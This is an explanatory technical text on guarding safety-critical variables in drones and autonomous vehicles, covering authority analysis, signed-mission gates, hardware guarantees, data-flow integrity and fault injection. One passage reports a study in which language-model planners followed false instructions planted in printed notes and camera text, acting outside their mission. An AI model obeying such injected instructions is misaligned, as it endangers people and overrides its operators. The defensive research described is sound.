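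Storing a flag as a pattern of several bits makes a fault less likely to produce a false "yes". Many programs keep a yes-or-no value in one byte and treat anything except zero as "yes". If a fault overwrites that byte at random, the result is "yes" in 255 cases out of 256. Suppose instead that "yes" is one particular 32-bit pattern, "no" is the same pattern with every bit inverted, and the software treats any other value as an error that forbids release. A random overwrite then produces "yes" about once in 4.3 billion cases, and a fault would have to flip all 32 bits to turn "no" into "yes".

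These odds apply only to accidental changes. The extra bits add almost no protection against an attacker who knows the pattern and can write to the variable. To protect against deliberate changes, the flag needs a check that the attacker cannot reproduce, such as a code computed with a secret key. It also needs a counter or timestamp, because otherwise an attacker could copy back an old "yes" with its valid code.

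Separate arm and fire steps guard against a single mistaken command. On the delivery drone, one command would prepare the winch and a second would lower the parcel, but the second would work only if the first had already arrived. NASA's *SWE-134*, a set of design requirements for safety-critical and mission-critical software, applies this rule more generally, requiring software to reject out-of-sequence commands if running them in that order could cause a hazard. It also requires "at least two independent actions by an operator" to override software functions. That rule would suit an override of the "area clear" label, since one mistaken key press could otherwise cancel the camera's warning.

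Two steps add little protection if they are not independent. If the same module writes both the "armed" flag and the "lower" flag, one fault in that module can set both. NASA also requires software to detect "inadvertent memory modification" and recover to a known safe state. As with bit patterns, this requirement addresses accidental changes. A checksum reveals a random change, but an intruder who can alter the flag may also be able to recalculate the checksum.

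Military practice also links the amount of testing to the amount of control that software has. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) connects the handbook to MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system-safety standard. Software has autonomous control if the design gives nothing else a chance to detect a problem and intervene, and semi-autonomous control if an independent safety mechanism has time to do so. A mechanical hook that stays closed under load could move the release software into the semi-autonomous category. For accidents of "critical" severity, this would lower the level of scrutiny by one step. For "catastrophic" accidents, the most severe kind, both categories receive the strictest level, so the hook would reduce the danger but not the checks required.

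Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, sets goals for each system as a whole. Its January 2023 edition calls for designs that limit the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and for safeguards against tampering in proportion to the possible harm. Engineers still have to work out which flags could cause an unintended engagement if their values were wrong.

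### Who can actually make the winch run?

A signed authorisation gives the impression that the operator controls the release. This may not be true if somebody else can reach the winch by another route. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, offer a way to check. They start from a protected transition, a change of state that matters enough to need explaining, and ask who can cause it by any available means, including updates, recovery procedures and maintenance access. They distinguish nine kinds of authority. The delivery drone could have all nine:

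| Authority | Power | On the delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Submit a request | A customer orders a delivery |
| Authorisation | Decide whether the rules permit a request | The operator's service checks that the address is eligible |
| Approval | Confirm one particular request | The operator signs the release |
| Command | Issue an instruction that can be carried out | The flight software sends the winch command |
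| Policy decision | Apply current rules to current conditions | The permission check runs |
| Policy update | Change the rules for later decisions | An engineer raises the maximum age of the "area clear" label |
| Veto | Block one route to the action | The winch controller refuses a command |
| Execution | Cause the transition, alone or with others | Whoever can in fact make the parcel descend |
| Evidence | Create, keep, suppress or certify records | The operator's staff manage the flight log |

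In this vocabulary, the drone's signed "release authorisation" is an approval. The difference matters in practice because changing the list of eligible addresses gives an intruder a different power from obtaining the signing key.

Execution differs from the other eight because the analyst has to derive it. Wu and colleagues divide the system into trust domains, groups of components that share an administrator, an update process, keys or some other point of compromise. A coalition of domains *X* has execution authority over an action *a*, written EA(*X*, *a*), if it can cause the transition without needing a decision from anyone outside *X*. The coalition is minimal if no smaller part of it could do the same.

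Suppose the winch needs a command from the flight computer and power from a relay with its own controller. The flight computer and the relay controller each check the operator's signature before acting. Neither can run the winch alone, but an attacker who controlled both could run it without a signature, because nothing else checks for one. The minimal coalition is therefore {flight computer, relay controller}, which doesn't include the operator. If one maintenance account can update both components, anyone with access to that account can run the winch, and the two components count as a single trust domain.

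The operator's approval would be indispensable only if it supplied something the drone lacks. For example, the winch could have a lock that opens only with a code, which the operator sends after approving the release. An attacker with both onboard components would then still need the code, provided the lock itself is sound.

Wu and colleagues applied their method to a protocol from Havenlon, their employer. The ordinary route to the protected transition requires five trust domains, but a route that replaces a certificate requires only three. The domain that runs Linux cannot complete the transition alone. They analysed a model of the protocol and did not establish whether anyone could bypass the boundary in a deployed product. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the method can only find coalitions that use powers the analyst has listed.

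The method still helps in choosing variables. The stored certificate in the Havenlon model does not start any action, so an analyst looking only for flags would probably overlook it. But replacing it reduces the number of parties an attacker needs, and the operator's public key has a similar role on the drone. The method also treats a veto as blocking only the route it governs, so if the winch controller has a test mode that skips the permission check, the variable that turns on test mode belongs on the list next to `release_ok`.

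Wu and colleagues treat evidence as separate from control over an action, unless a system uses a record as input to a later action. The drone does this with its record that the parcel has reached the ground.

### Safe actions that nobody authorised

Chepuri and Srivastava tested whether a physically safe action still needs an authorisation check. They used a gate called AuthGuard-R, which compares each proposed action with a signed mission. The mission specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits, an expiry time and the approvals required. A separate safety gate checks the action for physical risk, and the robot acts only if both gates accept it.

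The test used eleven unauthorised actions that would pass the safety rules, and seven legitimate actions as controls. The unauthorised actions included a changed destination, a substituted object, an area outside the mission, reuse of a finished mission, and a mission presented to the wrong robot. All eleven went through with no defence and with the safety gate alone. Using both gates blocked all eleven and let all seven legitimate actions through. The published breakdown by category accounts for only ten of the eleven unauthorised actions.

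The first result was certain in advance, because Chepuri and Srivastava had designed the cases to satisfy the safety rules. It shows that safe but unauthorised actions exist, but not how often they would occur in practice. The legitimate cases are also a small test of false alarms. Even if they had been a random sample, seven acceptances out of seven would be compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 35%, at the 95% confidence level. This leaves open how often legitimate flights would be rejected, which is the most practical question for a drone service with thousands of flights a day.

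In a second experiment, language models did the planning and received false instructions from sources such as printed notes and camera text. In 240 trials with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, the planners produced 109 actions outside the mission, and AuthGuard-R rejected every one. In the trials with fixed instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 18.3% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 83.3%. This difference is a good reason to keep the authorisation check outside the model, because changing the planner could otherwise change the protection.

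A signature protects whatever the operator signed, including any omissions. During development, Chepuri and Srivastava intended a robot to return to base only when a trusted reading showed a low battery, but they left this condition out of the signed mission. The gate therefore accepted an unwarranted return. Once they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

The prototype is about 1,800 lines of Python and has not yet run in a full simulator or on a robot. AuthGuard-R rejects an action if a signature is invalid, a field is missing or the mission has expired. A drone can safely refuse to lower a parcel, but it would be unsafe for it to refuse to land, a problem the tests did not cover. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore propose a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe position, under a separate policy with narrow conditions. The flag that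 declares an emergency then also becomes critical, because it gives access to actions outside the mission.

### Moving the check into hardware

All of these checks depend on software that an intruder might alter or bypass. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes moving some of them into a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Planning would remain in software, which would send the chip short messages with fields such as a sender, a time-stamp and a time to live. The chip would discard expired messages and hold back sensitive actions until a human approved them. Its timing would be predictable, which suits flags that expire within seconds.

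The proposal is a concept, without a prototype or measurements. The chip would also receive messages that software had already interpreted, so if the vision software wrongly labelled the area as clear, the chip would apply the correct rule to a false label.

A more ambitious proposal is to convince outsiders that a drone has certain constraints. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a "guarantee processor" that would sit in the same tamper-proof enclosure as an AI chip and monitor the chip's inputs and outputs. It could sign statements about the chip's use or block forbidden uses. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the processor's secret keys, so it could no longer sign anything. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that states could use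 such devices to show each other that their military drones require a human in the loop.

This would protect the stored setting "human approval required" and the rule that depends on it, but it would not show that a particular approval was for the target below the drone. Each authorisation would still need to be tied to a specific target and given an expiry time.

Aarne and Petrie call the application to drones "quite speculative" and list several obstacles. Someone would have to turn an arms-control commitment into rules that a processor can check. A device that only verifies could not stop a state from ending verification and breaking its promise at any moment. A state might also replace the whole chip with an unrestricted one when war began, a problem that Petrie and colleagues consider very difficult. A chip also cannot easily detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether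 that drone is dropping packages or bombs.

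## How does program analysis find what a critical variable depends on?

Guarding `release_ok` achieves little if an attacker can change the values the software uses to compute it. Suppose the drone stores a maximum age for the "area clear" label, and an intruder raises it from one second to one hour. Legitimate code will then accept an hour-old label and write "yes" to `release_ok`. A guard on the flag raises no alarm, because legitimate code wrote the value. A defender therefore has to protect the flag's whole dependency closure.

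Software can do most of the work of tracing what a critical variable depends on, which nobody could do by hand for firmware with a few thousand functions. Static analysis examines code without running it and records what each instruction reads and writes. A tool can use these records to build a program dependence graph, whose edges show what influences what. Backward slicing follows the edges from a chosen variable towards its sources.

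### Tracing five lines by hand

Suppose this code sets `release_ok`, and the flag starts each cycle as "no":

```
1  offset = distance(position, destination)
2  at_place = (offset <= max_offset)
3  fresh = (now - label_time <= max_age)
4  if at_place and fresh and authorised:
5      release_ok = area_clear
```

Line 5 copies the label into the flag, so `release_ok` has a data dependency on `area_clear`. Line 4 decides whether line 5 runs at all, so `release_ok` also has a control dependency on `at_place`, `fresh` and `authorised`. Following both kinds of dependency backwards takes four rounds:

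| Round | Variables added | Where the dependency is | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `release_ok` | – | 1 |
| 1 | `area_clear`, `at_place`, `fresh`, `authorised` | Lines 4 and 5 | 5 |
| 2 | `offset`, `max_offset`, `now`, `label_time`, `max_age` | Lines 2 and 3 | 10 |
| 3 | `position`, `destination` | Line 1 | 12 |
| 4 | None | – | 12 |

In symbols, let *D*(*S*) be all the variables on which members of *S* directly depend. The tool starts with *S*₀ = {`release_ok`} and repeats

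*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ∪ *D*(*S*ₖ)

until *S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ. The set has then reached a fixpoint, meaning that another round would add nothing. This always happens eventually, because a program has a finite number of variables.

A tool that followed only data dependencies would find `release_ok` and `area_clear` but miss the other ten variables, including `max_age`, the setting the intruder changed.

In the complete program, the search would continue from `position` into the estimator and from `authorised` into the code and data that verify the operator's approval.

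### How OAT builds and checks its set

*OAT* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2018) automates this search for small embedded devices. It is a compiler and checking system that provides attestation, in which the device sends a signed report that lets a remote operator verify that nobody interfered with an operation.

In one example, a robotic arm receives a command from a remote controller, reads a sensor to check that it is ready, and then moves. The command has an operation, such as "move", and parameters, such as the target position. The code that reads the sensor has a memory error, so malformed input can overwrite the stored command. If only the parameters change, the program still runs the authorised operation in the usual order, but the arm goes to the wrong place. The arm then reports success, and the controller may tell other arms to carry out the next steps.

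OAT starts with two groups of variables. The compiler identifies control-dependent variables, such as the conditions of branches and loops, which determine what code runs. Programmers mark semantically critical variables, such as the arm's stored command, whose values affect the outcome without changing the path through the code. Sun and colleagues leave the marking to programmers because it is subjective and depends on what the program is for. A context table from a hazard analysis could make it more systematic, since the table already lists the conditions the software must represent correctly.

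Next, the compiler also treats pointers to the variables in both groups as critical. A pointer holds a memory address, so a program can use it to change a variable without naming that variable. The compiler then traces data dependencies backwards until it finds no new variables, so programmers need to mark only one variable for each piece of critical data. OAT can leave control dependencies out of this trace because it already treats branch conditions as critical.

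OAT applies a define-use rule to every variable in the enlarged set. A definition is an instruction that is supposed to write the variable, and a use is an instruction that is supposed to read it. For a critical variable *cv*, a use *u*, and the last definition *d* before that use, the rule is

*V*_b(*cv*, *u*) = *V*_a(*cv*, *d*),

where *V*_b is the value immediately before the use and *V*_a is the value immediately after the definition. In other words, the value that the program reads must be the one it last wrote. This is what integrity means for a single variable. If the rule holds throughout the closure, the flag's value is the result of legitimate calculations on unaltered inputs, though it may still be false if a sensor reading was false to begin with.

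To check the rule, OAT copies the value at each definition into TrustZone, an area of memory that ARM processors isolate from ordinary software. At each use, it compares the current value with the copy. On the robotic arm, the altered parameters would no longer match their copies. OAT records the mismatch in the signed report, so the controller may find out only after the arm has moved. A drone would have to respond immediately by keeping the winch still. This should be feasible because the comparison is made on the device.

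OAT checks that legitimate writes to an array stay within its bounds, because a write that ran past the end into another critical variable could cause OAT to record the wrong value as correct. It also checks control flow, because an attacker who could redirect the program might skip the comparisons.

### Why the early figures may not apply to an autopilot

Sun and colleagues (2020) tested OAT on five programs: a syringe pump, a house alarm, a remote movement controller, a rover controller and a light controller. The programs had between 4 and 20 critical variables each, averaging 9. The checks slowed operations by 2.7% on average and by 4.5% at most.

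OAT also needed checks at 74% fewer places in the code than address-based checking, which tests whether each instruction may access a given memory address. The reduction ranged from 93% for the movement controller to 56% for the rover controller, where the team had marked most of the variables as critical, so the benefit depends on keeping the set small. OAT detected the attacks in the team's tests, but the team had inserted the vulnerabilities itself and describes the tests as simple.

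These figures may not carry over to an autopilot, mainly because of timing. The test operations took about 2.5 to 10 seconds, so OAT's fixed overhead of 64 milliseconds for starting and finishing an attestation hardly mattered. Each switch into TrustZone and back took another 45 microseconds. The main loop of ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, runs 400 times a second, which leaves 2.5 milliseconds per cycle. At 45 microseconds each, about 55 switches would fill the whole cycle, leaving no time for the autopilot's own work.

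Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ARI*, counted more than 3.1 million control-flow events a second during a test flight of ArduPilot's software for multi-rotor drones. When they applied existing attestation methods directly to this software, the run-time overhead was 522%, enough to stop the drone from flying. The OAT prototype also handles only single-threaded programs, whereas an autopilot runs many tasks concurrently.

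Designers have to reserve enough time for the longest a task can take, its worst-case execution time, and average slowdown is a poor guide to that. *Balancing Security and Schedulability* (Li, Sudvarg and colleagues, 2026) measured both on six robotic and vehicle platforms. One defence it tested, SafeStack, moves risky local variables to a separate area of memory. SafeStack's average overhead was below 0.1% in earlier benchmarks, but it more than doubled the worst-case time of a robot's localisation task. A defender therefore has to measure the worst-case time of the checks on the machine that will run them.

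### Checking every value instead

Data-flow integrity removes the need to choose which variables to protect. Before the program runs, static analysis lists, for each read, the instructions that may legitimately have written the value. As the program runs, it records which instruction last wrote each value and checks that record against the list at every read. If the lists are accurate, this protects the whole dependency closure without anyone having to calculate it.

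DataShield, another defence that Sun and colleagues compare with OAT, protects only selected variables by placing them in a reserved region of memory. It still has to check every write in the program, because any of them might wrongly write to that region.

| Method | Instructions with a check | What the check tests |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow integrity | Every memory read and write | Did a permitted instruction write this value last? |
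| DataShield | Every memory write | May this instruction write to the reserved region? |
| OAT | Reads and writes of critical variables | Does the value match the protected copy? |

Comparing values requires the fewest checks, but it gives weaker assurance about where a value came from. For example, if a corrupted pointer makes the software read the wrong variable, the check can still pass because that variable matches its own copy. In *ARTO*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) combine value checks on critical variables with a check on the address the program reads from. They report that their system stays within real-time limits on robotic vehicle autopilots and runs operations faster than earlier systems of this kind.

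Full data-flow integrity is too slow for many autopilots. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunistic Data Flow Integrity for Real-time Cyber-physical Systems*, found that it increased worst-case execution time by an average of 184% across eight platforms, including drones, cars and robots. For ArduPilot's throttle loop, the increase was 125%, and the autopilot can no longer guarantee its deadlines once the overhead exceeds 44%.

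Li and colleagues applied data-flow integrity to every task, which made tasks run late. A simulated TurtleBot, a small indoor robot, left its planned path and hit a wall. ArduPilot took longer to prepare for flight and then followed its commands less accurately. In some tasks, the worst-case time exceeded 100 times its original value, a much larger slowdown than in the 2024 study. The two teams used different hardware and estimated the worst case differently, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but both found it unacceptable for at least some real-time tasks.

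### Using the time that tasks leave over

Researchers have tried to reduce the worst-case overhead without giving up data-flow integrity. *RT-DFI* uses integer linear programming, a mathematical optimisation method, to choose the number and order of the checks. Wang and colleagues, who built OP-DFI for their 2024 study, found that tasks used only about 14% of their worst-case time on average, and that the processor often sat idle for the rest. OP-DFI estimates how much time will be left over and runs as many checks as will fit.

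OP-DFI added only 2.7% to the worst-case time while checking 95.5% of all memory operations, and 99.3% of those involving control variables. OAT's figure is also 2.7%, but it measures average slowdown. OP-DFI's average slowdown was 157.5%, so a task that normally used 14% of its reserved time would use about 36% and still meet its deadline. The results are partly estimates because processors with the memory-protection feature that OP-DFI uses were not publicly available, so the team substituted other instructions to measure performance.

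OP-DFI can protect part of a program only if that part includes every data and control dependency of each variable in it. The set of protected variables may shrink during a cycle but cannot grow, because an attacker might already have changed a variable that was unprotected earlier in the cycle.

A routine in the PX4 autopilot illustrates how these groups form. It calculates a target tilt from the roll and pitch commands and a stored maximum tilt, and a target heading from the current attitude estimate. Because the two calculations have separate sources, OP-DFI can prioritize the tilt and its dependencies without including the heading. The team chose the tilt because a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much each variable affects the result, showed that it mattered more. A dependence graph alone could not have shown this, since an edge records that one value influences another but not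 how strongly.

An attacker might try to keep the processor busy so that fewer checks run. On the three platforms the team studied more closely, the version of the program that runs when a cycle has no spare time checked only 9% to 16% of memory operations. But the inputs that use up all the spare time made up only about 0.02% of the possible range and could reach only about a quarter of the security-sensitive function calls. Wang and colleagues describe these measurements as a first step towards assessing how easily an attacker could exploit the system. For a flag such as `release_ok`, checking a small fixed set in every cycle may be better than broad coverage that shrinks when the processor is busy.

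Li and colleagues choose defences for whole tasks instead of individual variables. Their optimisation tool gives each task the strongest combination of defences that still lets the system meet its deadlines. In a case study on ArduPilot, this selective protection stopped a memory-corruption attack and reduced the control errors that full data-flow integrity had caused. A defender could use such a tool to protect the winch task more strongly than the battery display task, but a critical value would still need protection in every task that can write to it.

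### Why the closure grows too large

Pointers make static analysis imprecise. Suppose the drone's software contains the line `*p = reading`, which stores a sensor reading at whatever address the pointer `p` holds. If `p` can only point to the battery log, the line has no effect on `release_ok`. But if the analysis cannot rule out that `p` points to `max_offset`, it must add `p` and `reading` to the closure, along with everything that can influence them. A few such pointers can add large, otherwise unrelated parts of the program.

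OAT uses Andersen's pointer analysis, a standard method that finds the addresses a pointer might hold, ignoring the order in which statements run. If `p` points to `max_offset` while the drone loads its settings and to the battery log for the rest of the flight, the analysis treats both addresses as possible throughout. A more precise analysis could separate the two periods, but it would take longer and might be impractical for a complete autopilot.

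The extra dependencies take up processing time and can weaken data-flow integrity. If the list of permitted writers for `max_offset` wrongly includes `*p = reading`, an attacker who redirects `p` can change the setting without triggering an alarm. If the analysis misses a real dependency, data-flow integrity may raise a false alarm on a legitimate write, and a search for critical variables will leave a route to the flag unprotected. Defenders therefore usually prefer a closure that is too large, even though it takes more resources to protect.

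Some of the growth comes from real dependencies. In a control loop, the position estimate influences the motor command, and the estimator may use that command to predict the next position, which puts each value in the other's closure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if all of a program's variables depended on one another, OP-DFI might never have enough time to protect any of them. This did not happen on their eight platforms, but dependencies did affect how much OP-DFI checked. It checked 97% of memory operations on a robotic arm and 95% on a wheeled robot, even though the arm had less spare time and its checks took relatively longer. The team attributes the difference to the arm having fewer dependencies among its variables.

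### Cutting dependencies with compartments

Designers can shrink the closure by changing the software's architecture. If hardware or inserted checks prevent the battery-logging code from writing outside its own memory, `*p = reading` can no longer change `max_offset`, wherever `p` points. The analyst can then delete that edge from the dependence graph. A section of code isolated in this way, together with its data, is called a compartment.

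ARI, the 2023 attestation system, uses compartments to limit what it has to measure. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over a delivery drone's video-processing code and uses it to release the package in mid-flight. ARI isolates such code from the safety-critical functions, records every transfer between compartments, and makes detailed measurements only inside the critical ones. With the attitude controller in a critical compartment, the overhead on ArduPilot was 10.7%, and every real-time task met its deadline. However, ARI gathers evidence for a remote verifier, and if the network connection is poor, the verifier may receive it only at the end of the mission, when the drone may already have dropped the package.

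Compartments also give analysts a shorter list of variables to inspect. Chameleon, Salehi and Pattabiraman's recovery system, divides an autopilot's firmware into between 12 and 26 compartments by task and finds the functions through which the program enters and leaves each one. Inputs are the variables that these functions use but do not define, and outputs are the values that they store or return for use elsewhere. Developers do not have to mark anything for this analysis. ArduPilot's software for multi-rotor drones had 26 compartments, with an average of 17 inputs and 7 outputs each. PX4 had 14 compartments, with an average of 28 inputs and 18 outputs each.

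These inputs and outputs are useful candidates for protection, but the tool does not assess whether a wrong value could hurt anybody. It also examines only the entry and exit functions, so it may miss a shared variable that is read by a function deeper inside a compartment. Chameleon does add general state variables such as position and velocity separately. Its dependence graph relies on type-based alias analysis, which assumes that pointers to different types of data point to different memory locations. This probably separates few variables in control software, because so many values are floating-point numbers.

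Chameleon needs each compartment's inputs and outputs to train a small neural network for that compartment. When existing control-flow or data-flow checks detect an attack, the network takes over from the compromised code so the vehicle can continue. Across five simulated missions under attack, the vehicles ended an average of 7.8 metres from their destinations. Processor overhead on three real vehicles averaged 8.5%.

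Salehi and Pattabiraman counted a mission as recovered if it ended within 10 metres of its destination. That is reasonable for a flight between waypoints, but an error of that size could put a delivery on the wrong property. Their threat model excludes data-only attacks, so the results do not show that the drone would recover if someone changed `max_age` or `release_ok` while the program continued to run normally.

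Compartments could make the five-line example easier to protect. Suppose the winch controller runs all five lines in one short, isolated routine and uses the result immediately. Other code then can't change `offset`, `at_place`, `fresh` or `release_ok`. If the designers also keep `max_offset` and `max_age` in memory that is read-only during flight, six of the twelve variables still need in-flight checks: `position`, `destination`, `now`, `label_time`, `area_clear` and `authorised`.

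The other six variables remain critical, but the defender now has to trust the isolation and the read-only memory to protect them. The closure of `position` still extends into the estimator. Moving the estimator into its own compartment would stop unrelated code from altering its internal state, but the estimator would still have to accept sensor readings from outside.

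## How do experiments find critical variables that analysts overlook?

A dependence graph lists the several hundred values that may influence the delivery drone's position estimate but does not rank them. An analyst who ranks them by reading the code will probably put familiar ones such as speed and height near the top, and could easily miss an obscure scaling factor that matters more than either. Engineers can find such factors by changing values in a simulator and measuring what the aircraft does.

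### Changing one value at a time

This technique is fault injection. The team first chooses a physical measure of harm, such as the distance between the hanging parcel and the nearest person. It then simulates the mission without interference, to get a reference run. Next it repeats the mission, changes one variable at one moment, lets the software carry on, and compares the physical outcome with the reference. After many repetitions with different wrong values, moments and weather, each variable *v* gets a score,

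score(*v*) = *H*(*v*) / *N*(*v*),

where *N*(*v*) is the number of runs with a change to *v* and *H*(*v*) is the number of those runs that ended in harm.

Suppose the team runs 400 simulations for each variable. Changing the wind estimate causes harm in 40 of them and changing `release_ok` in 12, so the scores are 10% and 3%. But the drone might have been hovering above a person in only those 12 runs, which would mean that every change to `release_ok` in that situation was harmful. Ranking by the average is reasonable for accidents, which happen at more or less random moments. An attacker may be able to choose the moment, so a security ranking should use each variable's highest score in any type of scene, which is 100% for `release_ok`.

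Engineers also use fault injection to test protection that they have already installed. To choose variables, they run it before deciding what to protect.

### How far an error travels

Simulating whole missions takes time, and a high score doesn't show how the harm happened. A faster approach is to measure how errors pass through each part of the software and combine the results. Hiller, Jhumka and Suri did this in *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software* for a system that stops aircraft on short runways by braking a cable. Its six software modules read sensors, calculate a target brake pressure and set a valve.

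Their basic measure is permeability, the probability that an error in a module's input *i* produces an error in its output *k*:

*P*(*i*, *k*) = Pr(error in *k* | error in *i*).

The researchers estimated it by flipping each of an input's 16 bits at ten moments in each of 25 simulated landings, for a total of 4,000 injections per input. The estimate is the proportion of injections after which the output differed from the reference run.

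A signal's exposure is the sum of the permeabilities that lead directly into it. Exposure can exceed 1, so it serves only to rank signals by how readily errors reach them. Three years later, Hiller, Jhumka and Suri, in *EPIC*, added impact, which ranks signals by how readily their errors reach the system's output. The weight *w* of a path is the product of the permeabilities along it, and the impact of a signal with several paths to the output is

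impact = 1 − (1 − *w*₁)(1 − *w*₂)(1 − *w*₃)…

This would be an exact probability if the paths were independent. They usually aren't, so impact is also only a ranking.

The braking software has a flag, `stopped`, that records whether the aircraft has come to rest. In the earlier measurements, an error in the flag reached the target pressure with probability 0.371. It also reached a checkpoint counter with probability 0.209, and errors in the counter reached the target pressure with probability 0.457. From the target pressure, errors passed to the valve command (0.884) and then to the valve itself (0.860). The flag therefore has two paths to the valve:

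*w*₁ = 0.371 × 0.884 × 0.860 ≈ 0.282
*w*₂ = 0.209 × 0.457 × 0.884 × 0.860 ≈ 0.073
impact = 1 − (1 − 0.282)(1 − 0.073) ≈ 0.33

The same calculation for other signals gives the impacts in this table. The exposures are the published ones.

| Signal | Exposure | Impact on the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Target pressure | 2.815 | 0.76 |
| Valve command | 1.804 | 0.86 |
| Distance count | 0.488 | 0.54 |
| "Slow speed" flag | 0.225 | 0.65 |
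| Measured pressure | 0.000 | 0.79 |
| Clock | 0.000 | 0.56 |
| "Stopped" flag | 0.000 | 0.33 |

The last three signals have no exposure but a considerable impact. None of the errors injected into the sensor inputs changed the `stopped` flag, probably because a sensor error can easily distort the aircraft's apparent speed but is unlikely to make it zero. An attacker who can write to memory can change the flag directly.

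Hiller and colleagues at first advised against guarding the measured pressure because errors rarely reached it, even though their check detected those errors very well. They changed their minds after using the impact measure, and then compared two sets of guards. One set covered the four signals they had chosen by propagation alone, and the other added three more, including the measured pressure and the clock. Both sets detected the same proportion of errors when errors entered only through the sensors. When they injected errors at 200 places in memory, over 5,000 runs, the smaller set detected just over half as many errors in the main data area as the larger one, and did even worse on the stack, where programs keep temporary values.

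This result suggests using exposure to assess attacks that begin with a false sensor reading, and impact to assess those that begin in memory. A defender who faces both kinds should not drop a variable just because its exposure is low.

The "slow speed" flag stayed unguarded in both sets, although it ranked very high in impact. The available checks tested whether a value was within its range and changed at a plausible rate, which works badly for a yes-or-no value.

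The measures count any difference from the reference run as an error, even a harmless one. If a system has several outputs, its designers can correct for this by multiplying a signal's impact on each output by that output's criticality *C*, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a drone's winch has a criticality of 1 and its status light 0.05. A signal with an impact of 0.9 on the light alone would then score 0.045, and one with an impact of 0.3 on the winch alone would score 0.3.

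A more serious limit is that Hiller and colleagues stopped comparing runs once an error had affected the physical system and begun to return through the sensors. They argue that this matters little if the physical system responds slowly to small disturbances. It could matter a lot for a drone, because a false position estimate does harm by moving the aircraft. An experiment on a drone or a car therefore has to include the vehicle's motion.

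### Finding the dangerous moment

Including motion makes critical variables harder to find, because a self-driving car corrects most errors before they have any effect. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes 5,000 random fault injections into two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's open-source Apollo. The injections took several weeks and caused no safety hazards. The software recalculated its commands many times a second, combined several sensors and smoothed its outputs, so a single wrong value usually disappeared. In most scenes there was also nothing close enough to hit.

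Their tool, DriveFI, therefore searches for moments when one fault would be enough. For each scene it calculates a safety potential,

*δ* = *d*_safe − *d*_stop,

where *d*_safe is the distance the car can travel without a collision and *d*_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe while *δ* is positive, both in the direction of travel and sideways. In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second when another vehicle moves into its lane, which reduces *δ* from 20 metres to 2. If a fault increases the throttle at that moment, *δ* falls below zero and the cars collide. A few seconds earlier, the same fault would probably have left enough room to brake.

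DriveFI counts a fault *f* as critical if the scene is safe without it and unsafe with it:

*δ* > 0 and *δ̂*_do(*f*) ≤ 0.

The hat marks a value predicted by a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables feeding into it. Jha and colleagues took the graph's structure from the architecture of the driving software and trained the network on simulated runs, some normal and some with random faults.

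The notation do(*f*) means that the model forces a variable to its faulty value and cuts the links from its usual causes, but keeps the links to its effects. This is different from looking up what normally accompanies that value in recorded data. For example, cars normally brake hard when something is in front of them, so hard braking is correlated with nearby obstacles, but forcing the brake command on in the model does not make an obstacle more likely.

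For Apollo, the team defined 41 types of fault, each one a variable with a particular wrong value. A driving scenario has 2,400 scenes, which gives 98,400 possible faults, and simulating them all at nine minutes each would take 615 days. DriveFI selected 561 faults from three scenarios in less than four hours. When the team simulated these faults, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, usually an accident involving a pedestrian. All 460 occurred in 68 of the three scenarios' 7,200 scenes.

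Jha and colleagues describe this as a 3,690-fold acceleration, which is 615 days divided by four hours. That leaves out about 54 hours of simulating the selected faults, which would reduce the factor to about 250. But the 615 days cover one scenario, while the 561 faults came from three, so in this respect the published figure is too low. The paper also gives 272 days in one place for what appears to be the same search. DriveFI is certainly much faster than trying everything, but the exact speedup is uncertain.

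The comparison with random injection also needs some care. If the 5,000 random tests had been an even sample from the same list of faults, about eight of them should have caused a hazard:

5,000 × 460 / (3 × 98,400) ≈ 7.8.

None did, so the random tests were probably milder. They included single flipped bits in the graphics processor and randomly chosen wrong values, whereas DriveFI chose from a list that included extremes such as full throttle or a missing obstacle. Some of DriveFI's success may therefore come from the kinds of faults it injected, not only from when it injected them.

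### Why rankings disagree

Of the 561 faults that DriveFI selected as ways to cause a collision, 24% affected the throttle value, 18% the input to the controller that smooths the commands, and 15% the obstacle class that the software assigned after combining data from its sensors. DriveFI never selected 56% of the fault types, including faults in the camera's own classification of an object, which an analyst working from a list of hazards would probably have rated highly. The class based on combined data mattered more because other sensors could correct the camera's errors.

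A delivery drone with a single camera has no such correction, so its camera label might rank near the top. Rankings can differ even between two cars. Errors in lane markings and missing obstacles did much less damage in DriveAV than in Apollo, partly because DriveAV has a separate neural network that detects free space on the road. A defender has to repeat the experiment after adding or removing a backup, and should not reuse a ranking from another machine.

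Different measures can also rank the same machine's variables differently. In tests on Apollo that did not target dangerous moments, Jha and colleagues counted how often the car came closer to an obstacle, or strayed further from the centre of its lane, than in any fault-free run. Steering errors did this in 46% of simulations, lane classification errors in 43%, obstacle classification errors in 10% and throttle errors in 7%. The throttle therefore ranks last of these four by this measure, although it ranks first in DriveFI's selection.

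The throttle results make sense because a car can often recover from unwanted acceleration by braking. In one DriveAV run, the car recovered from 30 consecutive wrong throttle values, but in an Apollo run the same number of errors left the car too little time to stop. The low average is useful for judging accidental faults, while the targeted result better indicates what an attacker who can choose the timing could achieve.

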